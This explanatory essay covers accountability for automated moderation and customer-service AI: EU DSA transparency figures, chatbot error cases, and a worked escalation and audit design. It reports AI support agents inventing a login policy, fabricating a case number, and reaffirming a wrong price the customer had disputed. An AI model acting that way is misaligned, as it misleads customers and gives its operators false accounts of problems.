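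The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for these reports from July 2025. The template includes three measures of the software's performance. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of the posts it acted against that broke the rules, so wrong removals lower it. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught.

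Trujillo and colleagues collected the first reports in this format, for July to December 2025. Three of the platforms gave these figures:

| | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube, excluding adverts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions on the platform's own initiative, from its report | 171.8 million | 258.7 million | 30.0 million |
| The same actions in the public database | 183.9 million | 169.2 million | 0.17 million |
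| Accuracy | 100% | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 96% | 97.6% | 86.4% |
| Recall | 52% | 93.8% | 0.15% |

The platforms almost certainly tested their software on different kinds of posts, so their results don't show that TikTok's software catches nearly every bad post, Facebook's catches half and YouTube's catches almost none.

If a platform's accuracy, precision and recall come from the same test, readers can use them to calculate roughly what share of the tested posts broke the rules. For TikTok, that share is about 96%, or 964 of every 1,000 posts. At the stated recall, the software would have caught 904 of these and missed 60. At the stated precision, it would also have flagged 22 posts that broke no rules. Those 82 errors per 1,000 posts match the stated accuracy of 91.8%. With fewer rule-breaking posts in the test, the same recall and precision would have produced a higher accuracy.

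Ordinary videos can't be 96% rule-breaking, so TikTok probably tested its software on posts that were already under suspicion. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, which is possible only if about 1% or fewer of the tested posts broke the rules, so its sample looks more like everything people upload. A test on suspicious posts leaves out the violations that nobody suspected, so it tends to give a higher recall.

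Facebook's figures also show why accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly remove about 22 others, yet it would be 99.95% accurate. Software that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is hard to believe. If software took most of the 30 million actions and caught only that share of violations, YouTube missed well over ten billion. It reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts over the same period. The company probably counted violations in some unusual way or made a mistake. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube gave ranges where the template calls for averages.

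Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%. With that precision and recall, accuracy can't fall below about 89%, so the three figures can't all come from the same test. They may be averages of country results, since Snapchat reported by country instead of by language.

The platforms may also differ in what they count as an error. Article 15 doesn't specify who decides that a removal was wrong. A platform that removed a million posts and reversed 15,000 after complaints could report an error rate of 1.5%. If it had asked experts to re-check a random sample of removals, it might have found an error rate of 8%.

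Despite these problems, the precision figures give a rough idea of how many people are affected. TikTok marked 91% of its 169 million database entries as fully automated. If 2.4% of those decisions were wrong, as TikTok's stated precision implies, the software wrongly restricted about 3.7 million posts or accounts in six months, or about 20,000 a day.

The breakdown by language could be the most useful part of these reports, because a fault that affects only posts in Maltese would barely change an EU-wide average. But only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

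### What researchers found in the database

The European Commission has matched the database's categories to those in the reports, so anyone can compare the two. The first comparison found large discrepancies. TikTok's report includes about 90 million more own-initiative actions than the database does. YouTube's report includes roughly 180 times as many actions on user content as the database. X reported 20.9 million actions against posts that broke its own terms but sent none of them to the database, where it records only decisions about illegal content.

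The labels for automation are also unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation, yet marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the newer data. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported that a very high share were fully automated. X claimed that people had made nearly all its decisions on the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible.

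Some of this may be honest confusion. If software removes a photo because it matches one that an employee banned last year, a platform could reasonably call the decision either fully or partially automated. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define these terms more clearly and to run automatic checks on the reports before publication. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examines the database's 35 fields, notes that every published entry includes an answer on automation. Platforms are required to fill in that field, but their answers may still be inaccurate.

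The reasons are often vague. Article 17 requires them to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the Act sets no benchmark for this. The paper cites earlier research which found that most database entries only mention a breach of the platform's terms. That wouldn't help the cookery teacher, who needs to know that the software mistook her lesson for a weapons advert before she can explain the error. These studies examined the published entries, not the messages sent to users, which may give more detail.

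Some entries also arrive late. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, and TikTok sent nothing on 36 days in the six months. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs on the day of the decision, so prompt reporting is possible, at least for platforms with fewer decisions to report.

Outsiders can still learn something from such flawed data. Pinterest sent the database about two entries per monthly user in the second half of 2025, compared with about 0.5 when the database was new. The earlier count may have covered a shorter period, but such a rise would justify asking Pinterest whether its rules, software or only its record-keeping had changed.

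The data is less useful for explaining what a platform did. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion decisions from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful change in moderation, although platforms might be expected to adjust it when the risk of manipulation is high. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had carried on as usual or the database's structure had hidden any changes.

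Nobody can use the database to calculate error rates independently, because the entries don't include the posts. A researcher can see that a platform removed a video for advertising weapons, but can't watch it to check whether the decision was right. Leaving the posts out protects users' privacy, but only someone with access to the platform's records can check the decisions.

### Meta's appeal forms

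A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Those preliminary findings concern scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and are part of an investigation of Meta that the Commission opened in April 2024 and hasn't finished. The part dealing with Meta's complaint system ended without a fine.

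In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing a decision on Facebook or Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. An employee reviewing such an appeal would have had little information beyond what the software had already used. In the Uber case, by contrast, the Dutch court accepted that human involvement was plausible for the one driver the company had interviewed.

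On 30 November 2026 Meta promised to add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). It will also let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Many users had given up on the long process, so Meta never heard about some of the posts its software had missed. The European Commission has made these promises legally binding and given Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

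Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a complaint form with a text box and an attachment will be enough to overturn wrongful account bans, because Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate posts. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that the group had documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how software will be involved.

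The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the investigation didn't mean it had found Meta fully compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. Meta's reversal figures might help the Commission decide whether to do so. If reviewers read the new evidence, complaints with attachments should succeed more often than similar complaints without them. Meta doesn't have to include that comparison in its current reports, but it could easily make it.

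### What other companies could copy

A company outside the Act could give customers a specific reason for each decision with little extra work, since its software already has to record one. A delivery firm that automatically refuses a refund might write: "The courier's photo shows your parcel at number 14. Software made this decision. If you live elsewhere, reply with proof of address and an employee will check." This is more useful than "your claim did not meet our terms" because the customer knows which fact to correct. A firm worried about fraud could name the fact it relied on without publishing its detection rules.

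The label "automated" needs a definition that staff can't interpret in two ways. One option is to call a decision automated if it would have taken effect with nobody at work that day. Under this test, removing a photo because it matches one that a person banned last year still counts as automated.

A published error rate should come with its method. The delivery firm could state that two experienced employees re-checked 500 refusals, chosen at random from all those in March, and found 20 wrong, or 4%. It should give a separate figure for refunds it wrongly approved, because a single accuracy figure could hide a serious problem with refusals among thousands of easy approvals. (How many decisions to check, and how to choose them, is a matter for the audit design.)

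The firm should publish the counts behind its reversal rate. If it says only that it reversed a third of complaints, it could have received three complaints or three million. If it reports 40,000 refusals, 1,200 complaints and 400 reversals, readers can see that only 3% of refused customers complained. A sudden drop in complaints might mean that decisions have improved, or that a website redesign has hidden the complaint button.

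The firm should calculate all these figures from the log it uses to generate its messages to customers, to avoid the contradictions found between the platforms' reports and their database entries. It will still make mistakes in its reports. The EU's template rules let platforms publish corrected versions if they mark them clearly and keep the old ones public. Snap, which owns Snapchat, did this with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), which replaced the original after about a month.

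## Air Canada's chatbot: telling customers and staff that the AI was wrong

Online platforms in the EU must tell a user when they remove her post, so she knows there is a decision to dispute. Wrong advice from a chatbot comes with no such notice. The customer sees what looks like a helpful answer, and the company records the question as dealt with.

### The advice about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's answer, which was that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But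 the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after completing their trip.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for almost three months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". The employee also pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund, so Moffatt filed a claim without a lawyer at the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

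Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this implied the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", a phrase that news reports often wrongly attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one page more than another, or why they should have to double-check.

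Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two arithmetic mistakes made the damages C$20 too low. Rivers used C$1,630.36 as the total ticket price, but the prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36. He also calculated the bereavement fare for the first flight, with taxes and charges, as C$474.23, but his own figures add up to C$464.23.

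Getting that far took 15 months and required a screenshot and a death certificate. The decision doesn't mention any other customers, although anyone who asked the same question could have received the same advice. Some may have applied after their trip and accepted the refusal, and updating the chatbot would not have helped them.

### Three later cases

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. "Sam" from customer support replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was an AI and had made the policy up. After a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the cofounder Michael Truell apologised publicly. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*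 quotes him as saying that Cursor now labelled AI replies and had refunded the developer who raised the issue. A bug that appeared on slow connections had caused the logouts, so Sam had told customers who were reporting a real fault that there was nothing to fix.

The same month, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists. It gave the doctors three different specialist titles in three answers. Neither doctor had trained as a specialist, and two of the titles don't exist. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that brought the case, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as it received a warning letter. It then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for "specialist".

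Aesthetify admitted the error but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat it. In court it argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument, partly because the company had easily reprogrammed the chatbot, which showed that the company controlled it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with the Canadian one. The German ruling wasn't final as of June, and the court has allowed an appeal, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

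Aesthetify also said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which made no false claims about the two doctors. If so, checking the source material wouldn't have revealed the problem, so someone needed to check the chatbot's answers.

The third case began with a typo. In 2026, Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, when the new price was really for 48. The customer questioned it, and an AI agent confirmed the wrong figure (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). The company shut the agent down and sent the customer a correction. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, an article on a trade site, suggests that an agent should look up a price again when a customer disputes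 it, and pass the customer to a person if it can't. That seems right, because the customer had noticed the error and the agent disregarded the warning.

| | How the error came to light | What the company acknowledged | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer's screenshot | "Misleading words", but no liability | Said it would update the chatbot; the tribunal ordered payment |
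| Cursor | Posts on Hacker News and Reddit | Public apology | Labelled AI replies, refunded one developer, fixed the bug |
| Aesthetify | A consumer organisation's warning | The error, in a letter | Switched the chatbot off, then filtered its answers |
| Who Gives A Crap | A customer's query and a news report | The typo, in a statement to the press | Shut the agent down and emailed the customer |

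Outsiders exposed all four errors. Companies may find errors themselves too, but the ones they quietly fix rarely make the news. They don't have to wait for a complaint to find one. The Canada Revenue Agency launched a tax chatbot called Charlie in 2020. Five years later, Canada's Auditor General asked it six questions and it answered two accurately, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but anyone at the agency could have asked them on the first day. Charlie followed fixed rules, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so this problem is older than generative AI.

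### What customers need

Customers need to know that an AI answered them. A customer who gets an email signed "Sam" may assume that an employee looked up the policy. Customers also tend to be more dissatisfied when a humanlike chatbot fails than when a plainly mechanical one does, according to commentary from the University of Sydney (2026).

Customers also need a copy of what the chatbot told them. Moffatt happened to take a screenshot, and without it he would have had only his memory to set against the airline's web page. A company could email the transcript after every chat. If the AI took an action, such as cancelling an order, the email should specify the action and the reason, much as online platforms in the EU must when they remove a post.

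When a customer asks an AI agent for a person, the request has to reach someone. In April 2026 a content creator named Daniel Fisk Bennett spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to change his page name. When he pressed for a human, it gave him a case number. He asked whether it had invented the number, and it replied "Yeah, kinda", according to Mitchell. A company can prevent invented case numbers by having its ticketing system issue them and send the confirmation, so the AI can't write one itself.

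From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses with more than US$500 million in revenue to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or book a call back. Fines can reach US$5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the call back must take place within one business day.

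A right to speak to a person is worth much less if that person has no better information than the chatbot, and staff may be wrong too. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* describes 167 test calls to the tax agency's staff in 2025. The staff answered general questions about individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time, and questions about business taxes or benefits a little over half the time. The average wait to reach them was more than half an hour.

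Finally, the company needs to tell customers about errors it discovers later. Air Canada could have written: "On 11 November our chatbot told you that you could apply for a bereavement fare after your trip. That was wrong. If you bought a ticket because of it, we will refund the difference. Reply to this email, and an employee will handle your claim." A customer who receives this email doesn't have to prove what the chatbot said.

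### What staff need

Employees need to see the same conversation as the customer. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chat, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way. The evidence doesn't suggest they discussed when to apply. If the chat came first and the employee could have read it, a brief correction might have prevented the dispute.

Support staff also need the authority to put mistakes right. The employee who admitted the "misleading words" could report the problem, but no refund followed. Air Canada then had another employee defend a claim of C$880 before the tribunal, which probably cost a fair part of that sum. Letting support staff honour wrong advice up to C$1,000 would have been cheaper. The company would need to watch for edited screenshots, but it could settle most of those cases by checking its own record of the chat.

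Reporting an error should take a minute, for example with a button beside the AI's answer. It also has to be safe, because an employee who has passed on the chatbot's advice for weeks may keep quiet if reporting it means admitting her own part. The company can promise not to discipline employees for honest mistakes they report. It can also give credit for accuracy, which made up less than 9% of the performance score for the Canadian tax agency's call staff.

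Managers can easily overestimate how much checking goes on. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports on a survey of 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The leaders may know of reviews that the others don't see, but safety professionals would be the people most likely to do them. Only 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents.

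Anyone who reports an error should hear what happened next. An employee who hears that the company fixed the answer on Tuesday and is contacting 300 customers has a reason to report the next error, and she knows what to say when one of those customers calls.

### The look-back search

A look-back search starts from one confirmed error and finds everyone else it affected. This is a separate task from fixing the chatbot, which only protects future customers, just as reviewing Michigan's old fraud findings was separate from switching off MiDAS.

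Suppose Air Canada had done this in February 2023. It would first check the system's change history to find when the chatbot started and stopped giving the wrong answer. Then it would pull every conversation about bereavement from that period, say 4,000. A search for "90 days" might find 1,100 with the wrong advice.

The search will have missed some errors, because a chatbot can make the same false claim in different words, as Aesthetify's did with its three titles. So employees read a random 200 of the remaining 2,900 conversations and find four more errors, or 2%, which suggests about 58 in all 2,900. Reading all of them at a minute each would take about 48 hours, a reasonable amount of time to spend finding those errors.

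The airline would then match these conversations, about 1,158 of them, to bookings. Perhaps 300 of these customers bought a full-price ticket soon afterwards. The airline would write to all 300, including those who never applied for a refund, since they may have learned the real rule and given up. Some people will have used the chatbot without logging in, and the airline could reach them only through a notice on its website.

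If each of the 300 received the same damages as Moffatt, refunds would total about C$195,000, compared with the C$812.02 Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. This expense is the main obstacle to look-back searches. A company saves money by settling only with those who complain, as Australia's benefits department did when it obeyed each tribunal ruling but went on averaging everyone else's income. The manager whose budget pays the refunds therefore shouldn't decide whether to search.

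The search also works only if the company kept the conversations. It can turn up more than the original error. If Cursor had searched for every reply about logouts, it would have found customers who had received the invented policy, and evidence of the bug in their complaints.

### Does admitting an error cost trust?

Companies may fear that admitting an AI error will make people think worse of them, and surveys give them some grounds. In a 2026 Medallia survey of 1,500 consumers, more than 40% said that human errors were more forgivable than AI errors, and only 7% said the opposite, according to CXM's *Consumers Are Less Forgiving of AI Mistakes Than Human Ones*. Medallia sells software for managing customer experience, so it benefits when companies worry about losing customers. It also asked about the error itself, so the result doesn't show whether people think better or worse of a company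 that admits one.

Zendesk found that 80% of customer experience leaders expect transparency about AI decisions to become non-negotiable, but only 37% offer customers any explanation. Zendesk sells AI customer service software, so it could profit from that gap. The 80% figure also reflects what managers expect, and customers may react differently.

The survey of American workers is a little more informative because it included a randomised scenario. Its sponsor, TRADESAFE, sells workplace safety equipment and gains publicity from the subject, but it doesn't obviously profit from one answer over another. Respondents read about a serious injury caused by a mistake in a safety procedure. When an AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department. The share was 49% when a person had written it and 39% when a person had reviewed the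 AI's draft. Only the gap between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts looks large enough to take seriously in a survey of this size. In a separate question, 63% said they would trust a safety policy less if they knew AI had partly written it, but 78% said review by a qualified person would increase their trust.

Disclosing the use of AI probably reduces trust somewhat, and evidence of a real check may restore some of it. Hiding the use of AI is also risky. Some of the anger at Cursor was about its AI having a human name, Sam.

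None of these surveys tested whether a warning helps people catch errors. A general notice that AI can make mistakes seems unlikely to help much, since it applies equally to every answer. A link to the official rule is more specific, but the chatbot's answer to Moffatt included one and Moffatt still relied on the chatbot. Stated confidence can also mislead, as it did in Sánchez's test with financial documents. A company could test whether a warning helps by adding it to a random half of its chatbot's answers and comparing how many wrong answers customers question in each half.

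It should count those catches as well as any change in trust, because lower trust isn't always bad. A taxpayer who learns that Charlie got four out of six questions wrong ought to trust it less.

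## A worked design for escalation and audit

If a company doesn't want to rely on outsiders to find its AI's errors, it has to choose which decisions a person checks before they take effect, and then look for mistakes among the rest. The following example works through the numbers for an invented online shop.

The shop's AI decides 100,000 refund requests a month. For each one it reads the order, the customer's message and the courier's records, then approves or refuses the refund and gives a confidence score. A reviewer needs six minutes per case, which costs €4 at €40 an hour. A wrong decision costs €200 on average, including the refund, the complaint and lost customers.

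### When a review is worth its cost

Call the chance that the AI is wrong about a case p, and the loss from an error L. If the decision takes effect without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the shop pays the cost of the reviewer's time, c, and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses a wrong decision or reverses a correct one. If d is the catch rate and f the wrongful reversal rate, the expected cost is

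c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL

Review pays when this is less than pL. Moving every term that contains p to one side gives

p > (c + fL) / ((d + f)L)

Suppose the reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions. If they catch 80% of wrong ones, a case deserves review only if the AI's chance of being wrong is at least 8/164, or about 5%. If they catch 13.6%, as testers did at Claude Code's permission prompts, the threshold is 8/31.2, or about 26%. The 13.6% figure comes from a different task, so it is only an illustration.

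The formula implies that weak reviewers should look at fewer cases, because each review still costs €4 and carries the same risk of making a correct decision wrong, but prevents fewer errors. Suppose the shop escalates 5,000 cases a month and the AI is wrong in 12% of them, or 600.

| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors fixed | 480 | 82 |
| Errors introduced | 88 | 88 |
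| Saving before paying the reviewers | €78,400 | −€1,280 |
| Cost of the reviews | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Result for the month | €58,400 gain | €21,280 loss |

The weaker reviewers do slightly more harm than good even before counting their wages. If reviews were free, the threshold would be f/(d + f), which is 2.4% for the better reviewers and 12.8% for the weaker ones. As the stakes rise and L grows, the reviewer's wages matter less and the threshold falls towards those same two figures, but never below them. The importance of a decision is therefore a poor argument for human review if nobody has measured how well the reviewers check.

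The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is rarely true. Say a wrong refusal costs €200 but a wrong approval costs only €50, because the shop just pays a refund it didn't owe. With the better reviewers, a refusal is worth reviewing once the AI has a 3% chance of being wrong, and an approval only once that chance reaches 18%. The shop would review many more refusals than approvals, which is a milder version of letting software approve insurance claims but never deny them.

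### A second check, or no automation

When people are poor at spotting the AI's errors, a second automated check may be worth more than a reviewer. For example, a small program could recalculate the return deadline from the order database. If the check costs two cents, catches half the errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of correct decisions, it pays for itself whenever p is above 1%. But it needs to use different evidence from the AI, or it will probably make the same mistakes.

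For some cases the shop should not use the AI at all. Suppose it gets 30% of claims for made-to-measure curtains wrong. Review clearly helps, but even the better reviewers would leave 7.4% of the decisions wrong, because they miss a fifth of the AI's errors and change a few correct answers to wrong ones. If an employee who starts from the customer's measurements gets only 4% wrong, starting from the AI's answer makes the decisions worse.

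A ban also makes sense where no later correction can repair the damage and nobody has shown that reviewers catch the errors. For the refund desk, that might mean never letting the AI report a customer to the police for fraud.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

If the reviewer catches every error and introduces none, the threshold falls to c/L, or 2%. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on what is now called the reject option, which lets a model decline to decide a case. The model should decline when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the cost of rejecting.

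A manager who can't put a price on a review can use the same rule with a different target. She could minimize escalations while keeping errors to at most 1% of the remaining decisions, or minimize errors while having people review only 5% of cases. Franc and colleagues prove that all three versions lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and escalating those above a threshold. The 5% version is probably the easiest for the refund desk, because it knows how many reviewers it employs.

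Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on the case, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model has low confidence on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these, the model should still decide. Learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the reviewer's expected error is the same on every case.

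The refund desk can apply this idea by using a different catch rate for each kind of case. Its reviewers may be good at judging photographs of broken crockery but bad at spotting forged receipts. The desk would then send a crockery claim to a reviewer once the AI's chance of error reached 5%, but a receipt only once it reached perhaps 26%. Alternatively, it could send doubtful receipts to a colleague who knows about forgery.

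More recent work accounts for limits on staff workload. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of nine fraud analysts with different skills and fixed workloads. Their method assigns each alert to the model or an analyst to keep the total cost of errors as low as those workloads allow. It cut that cost by an average of 8.4%. They advise against training the model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would do badly on the others if staff were away. This seems sensible for any team whose staffing varies.

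Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. The researchers simulated reviewers who improve briefly as they warm up and then decline, in one setting from 100% accuracy towards 70%. An escalation rule that tracked the workload beat rules that ignored it. That result is expected because the simulation included fatigue by design, but the Claude Code testers also caught less as their sessions went on. If the refund reviewers' catch rate slips from 80% to 50% by late afternoon, the threshold rises from about 5% to 8% and fewer cases are escalated, though shortening the reviewers' shifts would be better.

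The shop could also escalate one question instead of the whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies this approach for decisions that combine several separate judgements. If the AI's only uncertainty is whether a plate cracked in the post, a reviewer might settle that from the photograph in two minutes. The review would cost €1.33 and pay for itself at about 3%.

### Cases that should escalate but don't

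All of these rules need p, but the shop has only the AI's confidence score. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models estimate their own accuracy on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

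The models also escalated at different levels of uncertainty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model a hint with a stated accuracy and worked out the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An organization that lets the model choose when to escalate could therefore sharply increase or reduce the number of cases sent for review just by switching models. Explaining the costs to the model doesn't reliably fix this. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the share of cases it handled correctly rose only from 62% to 64%, although it reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length.

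It seems safer to keep the rule outside the model and base it on past results. If 8% of the audited decisions with scores between 95% and 97% turned out to be wrong, the shop should use 8% as the error rate for that band, whatever the scores imply. It should do this separately for approvals and refusals. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and separate thresholds for each type of answer then work better.

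Recalibration has limits too. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a test of selective escalation on synthetic cases from four workflows, including payment release. Even after calibration, the system missed its preset error target, and the decisions it accepted included confident mistakes about security.

Confident errors are the hardest to deal with because they never reach the queue. Suppose a courier starts writing dates with the month first. A parcel delivered on 3 April appears in the records as 04/03, which the AI reads as 4 March. It concludes that the 30-day return period has ended and refuses the refund with 99% confidence, because the rule is clear and the date looks normal.

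In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which a model can't separate well, from novel ones, which are unlike its training data. A model may be confident and wrong about a novel case, so they describe a separate filter that screens cases before they reach the model. At the refund desk, the filter could send every case with a new courier or product line to a person. It would still miss the date fault, because 04/03 looks like an ordinary date.

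### When the queue overflows

If the shop escalates 5% of its decisions, reviewers get 5,000 cases a month. At six minutes each, that is 500 hours, the work of three or four full-time employees. A team with exactly 500 hours available would still fall behind, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save unused time from quiet days for busy ones. If the share then rises to 7% in the months after Christmas, the backlog grows by 2,000 cases a month. After three months, a new case would wait more than five weeks.

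In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show how an escalation rule can take the queue into account. Each escalated case adds the cost of its review and makes later cases wait longer. In their model, the total waiting involved in clearing a backlog grows roughly with the square of its length, so a backlog twice as long causes about four times as much waiting. The AI should therefore decide more cases itself when the queue is long. In a simulation with medical questions, a rule that ignored the queue did fine while the experts kept up, but much worse once they couldn't.

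For the refund desk, a delay that costs €6 per case raises the cost of review from €4 to €10 and the threshold from about 5% to 8.5%. The higher threshold is right for refunds on cheap items such as socks. For expensive or urgent cases, the shop should hire help instead of raising the threshold, because the AI is no more accurate when the office is busy.

The shop also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the software refuses it after ten days, the refusal takes effect without human approval. A better default is to pay small claims automatically after the deadline and pass large ones to a manager, so that the shop bears the cost of its own backlog.

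### Sampling the decisions that nobody escalated

We can learn little from escalated cases about the other 95,000. Lenders have the same problem of selective labels with rejected borrowers. Saketos and colleagues point out that the problem can get worse over time. If early results overstate the AI's accuracy on some type of case, the system stops escalating that type and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm favours escalation where there is little evidence. The refund desk also needs a simple random audit of decisions that took effect without review.

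Suppose it re-decides 300 of them each month, which takes 30 hours, and finds no errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for interpreting such a result. If something hasn't happened in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than 3/n. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, so there could still be nearly 1,000 wrong refund decisions a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without an error and 300 hours of review.

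A random audit can also miss a small fault by chance. If the date fault affects 0.5% of the decisions, or 475 customers a month, the chance that a random sample of 300 decisions includes no affected ones is 0.995 to the power of 300, or 22%. If auditors recognise only 80% of the errors they see, the chance of finding none rises to 30%.

Sampling approvals and refusals separately makes the date fault much easier to catch. Suppose the 95,000 decisions consist of 80,000 approvals and 15,000 refusals. All 475 victims of the fault are among the refusals, where they make up about 3%. A sample of 300 refusals would contain nine or ten of them, and the chance of missing them all is less than one in 10,000. The shop should therefore draw 300 refusals and a separate 300 approvals, which would take 60 hours in total to review.

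It then has to weight the results. If auditors find 15 errors among the refusals (5%) and 3 among the approvals (1%), the estimates are 750 wrong refusals and 800 wrong approvals, together 1.6% of the 95,000. Dividing 18 errors by 600 cases would give 3%, because refusals are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, so small groups need their own samples. A country that produces 2% of refusals would supply about six of the 300 cases. Finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Finding none in a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%.

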